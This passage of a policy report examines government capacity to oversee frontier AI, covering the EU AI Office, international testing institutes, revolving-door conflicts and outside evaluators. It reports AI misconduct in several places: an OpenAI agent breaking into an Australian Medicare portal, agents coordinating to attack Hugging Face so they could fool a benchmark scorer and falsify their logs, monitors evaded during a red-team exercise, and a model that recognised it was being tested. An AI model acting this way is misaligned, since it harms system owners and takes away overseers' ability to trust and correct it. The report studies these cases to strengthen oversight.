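The office has still attracted some strong specialists. The safety unit's first member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND, and later recruits came from Google and UK AISI. The unit has grown to over 40 people despite these rules, which have evidently slowed recruitment. Offering longer contracts and hiring technical staff faster would be easier than changing the citizenship rule, and might help almost as much.

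### Powers in force

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission couldn't investigate or punish breaches (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Any early access to models depended on developers' goodwill. Anthropic, for instance, offered its Mythos model to ENISA, the EU cybersecurity agency that supports the Commission's own specialists.

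Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents and information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR (2026). The Commission can also order a company to take a model off the European market, and McNeil reports that it reserves the right to interview company staff during an investigation.

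The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, delayed other parts of the Act but did not change these powers. The delayed rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring or medical devices. They now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. These dates come from *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. National authorities will enforce much of this part of the Act, and many are behind schedule. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their contact point.

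The AI Office started using its powers quickly. On 24 August it sent model providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent safety incidents, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

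The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during an evaluation, so the New York Times called it a murky area for enforcement. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post.

Even a full reply from a developer is useful only to people who can check it. In November three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results. They also wanted the office to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines, which suggests it had done little more than ask questions.

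*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (Martino Lena, 2026) adds that developers make judgements they don't have to disclose, such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. For example, a developer might report that its model failed to break into a simulated company network in 20 attempts, but not explain why it stopped at 20.

Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating how companies make them. It would be cheap and would help a small team know what to ask. Hungary has suggested the more ambitious step of placing EU safety teams inside the frontier developers. Stationing two people at each of five companies would take up a quarter of the safety unit's staff.

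### Outside experts

The AI Act gives the office two ways to use people it doesn't employ. The first is a scientific panel of independent experts, who must have no compromising ties to AI providers. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the office a "qualified alert". The office can then open an evaluation without having to find the problem itself.

The panel was operating by November 2026, when its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, met the member states' AI board. Its main value is probably its range of expertise, since a unit of 40 can't employ a leading specialist in every field from virology to election interference. A professor who wouldn't move to Brussels for a one-year contract might agree to spend a few days on a hard question. But panel members have other jobs, so they can't follow a developer week by week, and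 they may see less confidential material than the office's own staff.

The office can also appoint independent experts, from the panel or elsewhere, to evaluate a model on its behalf. Under the Act, it can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. The office could therefore hire a company with its own testing software and biologists for two months instead of building such a team itself. The developer couldn't simply refuse the test, as it usually can when an outside evaluator asks.

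Contracts reduce the office's need for staff to run tests more than its need for senior staff, because someone in Brussels must still choose the tests and defend the results if the developer challenges them in court.

### Smaller institutes and the network

Several smaller countries have set up their own testing institutes, and many of them work together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. UK AISI lists its members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. India, which hosted a global AI summit in 2026, is not on the list.

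The network's main joint work has been a series of testing exercises. The second, published in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, with help from Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and Australia, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

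Small countries have an advantage in this kind of test. A model might refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Swahili, and a team in Nairobi is better placed than one in San Francisco to tell whether the answer makes sense. The developer may have no testers who can read it. Pooling the work also lets each institute prepare questions in its own languages and get comparable results for the others.

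The third exercise, in July 2025, moved on to agents. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) reports that the same three countries led it and that the tests covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) lists the EU AI Office as one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. This is some evidence that the office could do hands-on technical work a year before it gained its powers.

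These exercises have mostly produced better methods. UK AISI describes their aim as refining best practices for testing advanced systems, and the network's members have since published a shared best-practice document. They reached a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. These shared methods spare a new institute much trial and error. But joining the network doesn't give a country the right to test a model before release, and the exercises weren't meant to decide whether a particular model was safe to launch.

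Singapore and Japan have had more influence in the network than the other small and middle-sized members, since they helped lead both exercises. Canada, South Korea and Australia took part in both without leading either. For the language tests, Australia borrowed researchers from Data61, the data science arm of its national research agency, CSIRO. Borrowing lets a government start testing before it has recruited a permanent team, although the researchers may have other projects to return to. Taking part in these exercises is only a rough guide to capacity, because it doesn't show how many people an institute employs, how much it can spend, or whether developers give it early access.

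Political priority seems to explain these differences better than the number of AI researchers in a country, at least for teams of a few dozen. By Zeki's count, India has more than seven times as many AI researchers as Singapore, yet Singapore helped lead the network's tests while India stayed outside the network.

The network's members also have different interests. In February 2026 NIST said the American centre would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement science. Britain coordinates the network, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*, but it can't make other members share what they know about unreleased models. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, doesn't appear in UK AISI's list of participants in the agent tests.

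### The Medicare breach

Australia had been in the network for more than a year, and had helped test how agents behave, when an agent broke into an Australian government website. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model researching the cost of public healthcare in Australia reached non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reconstructs what followed, mostly from the Guardian's reporting and OpenAI's account.

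| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The model gets into the portal | 0 |
| Mid-August | OpenAI discovers the breach | About 58 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 84 |
| 11 September | Staff read the email | 85 |
| 15 September | Services Australia tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the cyber intelligence agency | 89 |
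| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 96 |

The model found a way to make the server run its instructions through the public reporting page, without a password. OpenAI says the model saw aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says the model also wrote files to an internal server, which investigators were still checking in September, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). Both say there is no evidence that it reached anyone's personal records. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that the model may have affected three other government systems.

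Albanese raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay. Altman had met the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, earlier in September, and Marles says Altman didn't mention the breach. OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation first, but accepts that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

A bigger Australian testing institute could have done little about most of this delay. For the first eight weeks, even OpenAI didn't know what its model had done, and it found out only because the Hugging Face incident had prompted it to review earlier training and evaluation runs. An Australian institute could have tested OpenAI's released models without learning of a run on the company's own computers. Ordinary cybersecurity work to better protect the portal might have prevented the breach altogether.

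The delay over the next four weeks, from mid-August to 10 September, was a legal and diplomatic problem. OpenAI knew about the breach and could have told Australia within a day. It might have done so if the law had required it to report such incidents to the affected government, or if an agreement had named an official to call. The EU's powers would have helped only partly. The Commission can demand answers once it knows what to ask about, but the exemption for testing before release could cover an incident like this one.

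Australia was responsible for the last 12 days of delay. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day, took four days to pass the message to the country's cyber specialists, and waited another week before contacting OpenAI. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that emails and texts later released by the government also show delays in Canberra. A few people with the right training could have prevented most of this delay by recognising on 11 September that the email described an AI agent running commands on a government server.

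### Pooled expertise or national teams

The shortage of specialists is the best argument for pooling them. Finland and Norway have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety, and 20 other countries and the EU have backed the idea. If each of those 22 countries hired five testers, they would employ 110 people, about as many as UK AISI's technical team. But each group of five would struggle to cover biology, cyberattacks and loss of control, let alone build its own testing software. Working together, the 110 testers could form a full team for each risk. A developer would also find one body easier to deal with than 22, and harder to ignore.

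The EU AI Office is the best existing example of pooling, since it acts for 27 countries and can threaten to shut a company out of a very large market, which no small country could do alone. But its members want their own nationals on the staff, recruitment follows the rules of a large bureaucracy, and the work has to happen in one city. An international body might avoid some of these problems by opening several offices and hiring technical staff of any nationality, as UK AISI does. It would still need access to models, and the Trump administration opposes international regulation of AI. Canada's proposed international Technology Stability Board would face the same obstacle.

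Some oversight work is hard for countries to pool. Governments are reluctant to show other countries the weak points in their power grids or hospitals, so a shared body would struggle to test whether a model could attack them. Intelligence on who might misuse a model often stays within a country or a small group of allies. And when an AI agent gets into a government server, people with authority in that country have to find the logs, fix the vulnerability and decide whom to warn.

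A small country would therefore do best to rely on a shared body for most model testing and keep a small team at home for incidents, local languages and critical systems. That team needs enough technical skill to understand the shared body's reports and question a developer directly. Five to ten good people might be enough for a country like Australia, if developers know how to reach them at any hour.

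## Does hiring from AI companies make oversight less independent?

Hiring from AI companies puts a public body's independence at some risk, but nobody has measured how much. In older regulated industries, some officials were lenient with the firms that later hired them, while others were tougher than their colleagues. Most of that research covers people leaving for industry. The little evidence on people arriving from industry shows no difference in how they do the job. Governments can reduce the risk by making recruits sell their shares and keeping them out of decisions about a former employer, which loses far less expertise than refusing to hire them.

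### Two theories

The revolving door is the movement of people between a regulator and the companies it oversees. Economists have two main theories about how the prospect of a company job changes an official's behaviour. The capture theory is that officials go easy on companies that might hire them. The schooling theory is that they work harder and master complex rules, because companies pay well for that expertise. For example, a government tester who finds a new way round a chatbot's safeguards shows developers that they are worth hiring.

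Schooling has a cost too. Officials may favour needlessly complicated rules, because complexity makes the people who understand it more valuable.

Both theories are about officials who may leave. People who arrive from a company bring other risks, since they may own its shares, trust its staff or see problems the way its staff do. Cox and Thomas's *Revolving Elites* (2019) judged the research on staff leaving the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, to be inconclusive. Cox and Thomas themselves worry that the SEC's division heads may absorb the industry's cultural biases, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The good and bad of the revolving door depend on context* (2025).

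### Evidence from banks, courts and patents

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses about 34,000 online CVs of people who had worked for American bank regulators to compare job moves with the number of severe enforcement actions in each state and year. When enforcement was strict, more regulators left for the private sector, and the number of people joining the regulators rose even more. This fits the schooling theory. If regulators traded leniency for jobs, fewer of them should have left at those times.

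But the data don't link any regulator's decisions to that person's next job. Banks in trouble need people who understand the regulator, so departures could rise regardless of how those people had acted as regulators. Lucca and colleagues concede that their test is somewhat naive and can't rule out favours in individual cases.

*Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) looks more closely at individual decisions. It followed 336 SEC trial lawyers through 284 civil cases over false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31 per cent of them later joined private law firms. The study measured the lawyers' toughness by the damages collected, whether criminal proceedings followed and whether the lawyer charged the chief executive.

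On the whole, the lawyers who left for law firms had been about as tough as the others. Those who joined firms that specialise in defending clients against the SEC had been tougher, apparently because these firms wanted the prosecutors who were hardest to beat. Cases handled by lawyers who joined a firm at the 75th percentile for such work had 28 per cent higher damages, and a 7.4 per cent higher chance of charges against the chief executive, than cases handled by lawyers who joined a firm with a typical amount.

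The main weakness is that the data begin when the SEC files charges, so a lawyer who quietly dropped an investigation would not appear. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at a watchdog group, told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation.

The best evidence of leniency comes from the US patent office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) matched more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. The office assigns applications within each technical speciality more or less at random, so examiners can't pick easy ones from a favoured firm. Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to firms that later hired them. Those patents also received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations from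 later patents, a sign of lower quality.

The pattern alone can't show that examiners were hoping for a job, according to an article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. A firm might hire an examiner because it had enjoyed dealing with them. But Tabakovic and Wollmann found that the same examiners were lenient towards other firms in their eventual employer's postal district, and towards firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to look for work. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Friendly relations with one firm can't easily explain all of this, though the pattern could come from tacit habits as well as explicit deals.

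A more recent study, *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023), covers the whole US federal government. American law bars senior officials from lobbying their former agency for a year after they leave, and officials count as senior if their base salary reaches a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. The study found salaries clustered just below the threshold at 33 agencies, using payroll records for 22 million employees. It estimates that 49 per cent of staff at those agencies give up some pay, $6,400 on average, to avoid the ban.

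The SEC was exempt from this rule until 2013. After the exemption ended, SEC lawyers above the threshold had less to gain from leaving, and they increased their enforcement. That suggests the prospect of a private job had been weakening their enforcement, which seems to contradict the earlier study of the same agency.

Both results could be right. Lawyers may fight hard in the cases they bring, where a future employer can admire their skill, and still bring fewer cases. Similarly, an AI tester could run every test thoroughly but never propose the one most likely to embarrass a developer.

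### How far this carries over to AI

Patent examiners decide largely alone, and their supervisors mostly approve the work without checking it closely. A lenient decision also gives the firm the patent it wants. SEC lawyers, by contrast, work in teams and in public, and their future employers value skill at fighting cases.

AI testers have more in common with the SEC lawyers. Developers need people who can break safeguards, and a company that learns of a flaw before launch can fix it. UK AISI and its American counterpart can't block a release, so their testers can't offer approval in exchange for a job. An EU AI Office official who helps decide whether to investigate Google, or how large a fine to propose, could offer a company more. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that salary clustering was concentrated in agencies with broad powers, little supervision by elected officials and frequent contact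 with high-paying industries. The EU AI Office has broad powers and deals with a high-paying industry, though several layers of the Commission review its decisions.

Moves from government to industry threaten independent oversight more in AI than in law because AI has fewer employers. An SEC lawyer can choose among many firms, and deHaan and colleagues found none who had joined a firm they had litigated against. A government tester of frontier models who wants a company job will probably have tested the new employer's products. The patent study suggests that leniency extends to any firm that might plausibly hire the examiner, which in AI could mean every company the tester oversees.

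The pay gap is also much larger. In 2024, patent examiners with two years' experience earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000, and those with law degrees could start at up to $160,000 in private practice. UK AISI pays staff below senior leadership at most £145,000, and many staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A gap that large would tempt most people, but someone who has already given up that much money probably isn't taking the job mainly as a route to a higher salary.

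None of the four studies covers officials who own shares in a company they oversee. These officials gain financially when that company succeeds and, to some extent, when its rivals fail. A tester who held Anthropic shares might go easy on Claude and be unusually harsh on Gemini. Recruits without shares may instead be biased against their former employer. A researcher who resigned in protest could be too ready to believe the worst of the company's next model.

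Direct evidence on people hired from industry is thin. deHaan and colleagues had career histories for 195 lawyer-case pairs, less than a third of their sample. In 141 of these, the lawyer had joined the SEC from a private law firm. These lawyers were no more lenient than the rest, even when their old firm often defended clients against the SEC. This is mildly reassuring, but the sample is small, and a lawyer who leaves a defence firm doesn't usually keep a stake in its clients.

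### Who has moved between AI companies and government

Several senior people at the British and American testing bodies came from developers. According to UK AISI, Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance team before joining the institute, and Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield, a research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Paul Christiano, at the American testing centre, also came from OpenAI. But Adam Beaumont, UK AISI's interim director in 2025, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ, and Xander Davies, who leads its red team, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard.

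Despite these backgrounds, the institute has found fault with its leaders' former employers. The New York Times reports that by May 2026 it had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, and that its red team had recently bypassed the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. These findings rule out only the most obvious favouritism, because the institute keeps much of its research private and outsiders can't see whether it describes one company's flaws more gently than another's.

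The best count of moves from government to the AI industry comes from the Revolving Door Project, an American campaign group critical of the industry. On 3 August 2026, its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 98 senior Biden administration officials who had gone to work in the AI industry. Nine days later, its *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) put the total at over 100. OpenAI had hired 22 of them, Anthropic 14 and Meta 9.

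More than half of the people on the list therefore work elsewhere, and its "AI industry" category includes chip makers, consultancies, lobbying groups and venture capital firms. The group doesn't report how many senior officials left government, so the share who went into AI can't be calculated from its count. The list also covers only one administration and only departures from government.

The officials profiled in the newsletter mostly worked on defence, homeland security, diplomacy or subsidies for chip factories, rather than on testing models. Companies probably hired them for their contacts and their knowledge of how government works. Such hiring could weaken AI policy, but these cases are weak evidence of whether a tester would write a softer report in the hope of joining OpenAI.

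Britain has many well-known examples of people moving between government and AI companies, but no comparable count. The Guardian's *From Nvidia to OpenAI, Silicon Valley Woos Westminster* reports that former prime minister Rishi Sunak took advisory roles at Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025, that his former chief of staff also joined Anthropic, and that former chancellor George Osborne went to OpenAI. Sunak had founded the institute that now tests Anthropic's models. People also move the other way, and the government made a Google DeepMind vice-president one of its "AI ambassadors". A list of names can't show how common such moves are, because the press covers politicians' new jobs but not a mid-level tester's move to a university.

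UK AISI could fill much of this gap by publishing anonymous counts of the technical staff who arrive from each developer and who leave to join one. A study like the one on patents would still be hard, because a hundred testers working in teams on a few dozen models produce far too little data to detect a 10 or 15 per cent difference in how they treat a future employer.

### Selling shares

The clearest example of a share sale is Ian Hogarth's. In June 2023, Hogarth, a technology investor, became the first chair of the taskforce that is now UK AISI. He owned shares in Anthropic and three other companies within the taskforce's scope. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, he sold his stakes in Anthropic and two of the others, and arranged to make no personal gain from the fourth, Stability AI. The department fixed the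 sale price at the shares' value on the date of his appointment so that he couldn't profit from any later rise.

Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 its value looked likely to reach $900 billion. At that valuation, a stake worth £10,000 in early 2023 could have grown to as much as £2.25 million, before allowing for new shares issued to later investors. Hogarth called the decision "expensive" but right.

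Such a sale removes a recruit's direct financial interest, but the recruit gives up any future gain. An investor who is already rich can bear that more easily than a young engineer whose shares are most of their savings. Shares in private companies can also be hard to sell quickly. The rule costs least for people like Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic before any shares had vested. A government could help other recruits by letting them start on work unrelated to their former employer while they arrange a sale.

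### Standing aside

Recusal means staying out of decisions in which a person has an interest. Under one set of appointment terms published by the UK government, advisers must stay out of any matter in which they have a financial interest. If they have another kind of interest, they should stay out if there might be a danger of bias. Hogarth kept his job at the investment firm Plural while he was chair, but agreed to take no part in the firm's decisions on companies within the institute's scope.

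Recusal is harder when a conflict of interest affects most of a person's job. In 2026 Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, accepted a senior role at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, the government's research funding agency. Science minister McDonald (2026) told Parliament that officials had learned of the plan on 31 July and had agreed in August that Clifford would stay on, under terms that barred him from taking part in decisions that could benefit Anthropic and from using ARIA's information to the company's advantage.

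The appointment became public on 2 September. Two days later, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked in its *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) whether the government would ever consider a conflict of interest too serious for recusal to resolve. Much of ARIA's research involves AI, so it would have been hard to identify decisions that could not affect Anthropic. Clifford resigned on 6 September but agreed to stay until 6 November, and ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic during that period.

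Recusal is more workable for an ordinary tester, but it wastes some of their knowledge. If four people on a team of 20 came from OpenAI, keeping them away from OpenAI's models would remove a fifth of the staff from that work, probably including those who know the most about the models. They could instead explain how the company builds and monitors its models, while colleagues from elsewhere choose the tests and sign the findings.

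### Waiting periods

After leaving government, American officials may not represent private clients on matters they handled in office, and while still in office they must stand aside from matters involving a company they are negotiating a job with, according to Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors*. Under the one-year ban for senior officials, a former director of the American testing centre who joined OpenAI couldn't contact the centre on the company's behalf, but could advise OpenAI's staff behind the scenes from the first day.

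The ban probably doesn't cover most of the centre's testers. Its salary threshold excludes locality pay, the supplement federal employees receive for working in expensive cities such as Washington or San Francisco.

A longer ban might achieve little. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that extending it to two years would reduce leniency across the federal government by 0.5 per cent and the supply of recruits by 0.13 per cent. Abolishing it would increase leniency by 1.7 per cent and recruitment by 0.2 per cent. The effects are small partly because officials can avoid the ban by keeping their pay below the threshold. The model covers the whole federal workforce, so its results may not hold for AI specialists, who have far better outside offers than most civil servants.

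A ban on working for any developer would cost testers much more. If a tester could earn $2 million a year at a company, waiting one year would cost them about as much as they could earn in ten years at UK AISI's top advertised pay for staff below the senior leadership. Many would never apply. Chicago Booth's article on the bank study, *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*, includes a similar warning about limits on mobility. Bank regulators were already finding it harder to keep staff. Of those who started in 1988, 88 per cent stayed at least three years, compared with 64 per cent of those who started in 2008. The best educated left soonest, and departures rose when the economy was booming, as the AI industry is now.

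Britain assesses former ministers case by case. When Sunak applied to advise Anthropic, the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* noted that he had not had access to official information for 14 months and would not advise on specific UK policy. Officials knew of nothing he had learned in office that would give the company an unfair advantage, but they recognised a reasonable concern about access and influence. After 14 months, details of a particular model's weaknesses are probably obsolete, but knowing which officials make a decision and what persuades them stays useful for much longer.

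### Publication and review

Publication rights make favouritism easier to detect. If an institute can publish its methods and results, other researchers can ask why it gave one company's model 50 attempts at a task and another's only 5. These rights should also attract researchers who want public credit for their work. However, a developer may share less if it expects its flaws to be published, and some findings are too dangerous to release.

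Internal review can cover the secret part of the work. A second tester with no ties to the company could repeat a sample of each evaluation and check which tests the team considered but didn't run. This would catch the kind of leniency that the SEC lawyers' case records could not show. Lax supervision gave patent examiners wide freedom to favour a firm, and Kalmenovitz and colleagues think stronger internal governance may do more than longer bans. Internal review takes up scarce staff time, but it doesn't require recruits to give up money or a future job.

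### Networks and funders

Officials who sell their shares in a former employer can still have friends there. In the SEC study, damages were lower when the defending law firms employed more former SEC lawyers, but criminal proceedings and charges against the chief executive were just as likely. This could mean that SEC staff are more receptive to former colleagues, or that former SEC lawyers know which arguments work.

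AI safety is a much smaller field, with perhaps a thousand dedicated technical specialists. A tester's next job may depend on the good opinion of people whose models they are now testing, even if they never plan to join a developer. Reviewers from cybersecurity or medical statistics would help, because their careers don't depend on the same people.

Philanthropic money can create similar ties. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Jason Matheny, a White House adviser in 2021 and 2022, used a little-known law to bring in staff. According to the newspaper, Matheny and the staff had ties to a non-profit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, and the staff later promoted policies Anthropic supported. Some critics called this a conflict of interest.

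It is hard to tell from the documents whether the money changed anyone's mind, though they may show who paid for what. A donor who thinks advanced AI is dangerous might invest in a company that promises to be careful and also fund policy experts who share the donor's view. Those experts might have given the same advice without the grant. The donor's influence would then be over which experts reached the White House.

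Journalism about AI oversight has similar ties. Transformer, one of the main sources on the American testing centre's lack of influence, discloses that its primary funder is the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving. The disclosure lets readers look for a second source, though the funding doesn't make the reporting wrong.

According to openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute*, the institute, a think tank and consultancy, has placed senior staff in the British department responsible for AI policy. In one case, it hired the civil servant who led the government's AI programme, then lent them back to do the same job. The institute gets part of its funding from the foundation of Larry Ellison, founder of the technology company Oracle. openDemocracy calls this a potential loophole, since the rules on leaving government don't fit someone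 who changes employer but keeps the same job.

Ordinary conflict-of-interest rules can miss ties formed through grants, fellowships and outside salaries, because the person may own no shares in a developer. Declarations of interest could also cover any of these received in the past few years. Excluding everyone with such ties would be impractical because so many people enter the field through donor-funded fellowships and non-profits.

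### Excluding people or managing the conflict

The American and British governments dealt with ties to Anthropic very differently. In Britain, Hogarth sold his shares and stayed for years, while Collin Burns lost the top job at the American testing centre after four days. The objection can't have been to company researchers in general, because Christiano kept a senior post there. Mitchell reported that the Pentagon's chief, Pete Hegseth, had by then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk to national security". Excluding people because their former employer is out of favour makes a testing body less independent of politicians and does little to protect it from companies.

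There is still a reasonable case for holding the centre's leaders to stricter rules. Two months after Burns left, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's best models. If Burns had still been director and had recused himself, a deputy would have had to brief the department on one of the year's most important cases. The same problem would arise with a director from OpenAI or Google DeepMind, since a large part of the centre's work involves each company.

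Applying that rule to all technical staff would be far more damaging. In McAleese's count, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta employ 15 per cent of technical safety specialists. With Olson's higher figures for developers, the share is about 42 per cent. Including former employees would raise both figures. Current and former employees are also the people most likely to know how to draw out everything a frontier model can do.

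UK AISI's leadership in late 2025 suggests a workable compromise. The interim director came from an intelligence agency, and people who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind held senior technical posts. With this arrangement, a director without ties to a developer can make the final decision about any company, while the technical leads recuse themselves from decisions about their former employers.

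## Can outside evaluators or AI tools replace government experts?

Outside evaluators can do much of the testing and investigating that a government would otherwise do. But they can't fully replace government experts, because they see only what developers agree to show them and they recruit from the same small group of people as governments do. AI tools already do a lot of the evaluators' analysis, but they make mistakes that take an experienced person to notice.

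### How METR and Apollo Research work

METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, besides its leaders and policy team, so its technical team is about a quarter the size of UK AISI's. Donations, including some from UK AISI, pay for most of its work, and it earns a little from a contract to advise the EU AI Office on loss-of-control risks. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier developers' employees, but it uses large amounts of free computing credits from those companies.

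Apollo Research has chosen a more commercial model. In January 2026 it announced it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose, because it doubted a non-profit could grow fast enough to meet demand. According to Apollo Research (2026), venture investors are funding its products, while philanthropy still supports its governance and some of its research. One of the three board seats goes to a director independent of both the company and its funders.

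Apollo's main product is Watcher, software that monitors coding agents and blocks harmful actions. Sales could make Apollo less dependent on donors, but they could also create a conflict of interest, because Apollo wants to sell first to companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents, and it may evaluate some of these companies' models. Its research priorities have also changed. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) ranks evaluations second, behind basic research on scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer. A government that relied on Apollo for testing would have no say in such a change.

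Both organisations can test a released model without anyone's permission. METR did this with two DeepSeek models in early 2025, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Their access to unreleased models depends on terms agreed with the developer. The table shows the terms of four projects from 2026.

| Project | Time | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
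| METR's risk report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | One-month assessment window | Best internal models, their written reasoning and other non-public information | Companies could withhold non-public facts but not veto the report |
| Apollo's test of GPT-6 Astra | Three days | Near-final model, with visible reasoning for two days | OpenAI normally reviews outside work for confidentiality and accuracy |
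| Inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in | Six days on site | About 1,300 agent transcripts and the agents' message board | OpenAI could redact any non-public information |
| Apollo's pilot inside OpenAI | Four months | Models in training, test results and records of internal use | OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

The four companies could not veto METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an improvement on some earlier agreements that had required METR to submit reports for approval. But any of them could have left the project partway through without the public finding out. METR also acknowledges in the report that its need for good relations with companies affected which redactions it contested. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it thought was neither well supported nor very relevant.

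METR still published the uncomfortable conclusion that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" that runs without human knowledge or permission. Part of the evidence came from a METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, so a model that has to reason in writing would find it much harder to evade them.

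Short tests of a nearly finished model are becoming less informative, because models increasingly recognise them. Apollo Research found that Google's Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved much less than earlier models, but also remarked more often that it might be under evaluation. Once it wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". Apollo therefore had less confidence in the improvement. Records of how the developer's staff use the model in ordinary work would be better evidence, but only the developer has them.

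In September 2026 the leading developers promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Two months later, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the promise. For example, METR can set its own priorities, but only within OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

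The other three agreements are limited in different ways. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so publicly. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain its limits as essential. Transluce's review of OpenAI's own alignment tests will last six weeks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to oversight.

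### Six days inside OpenAI

The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in shows how much a small expert team can find out. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, established why the agents attacked and how they organised themselves.

OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be broken into that way. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave one another messages in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The attack's main aim seems to have been to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, so that the agents could fool it. Some agents also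 learned to falsify the record of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small tests of this technique.

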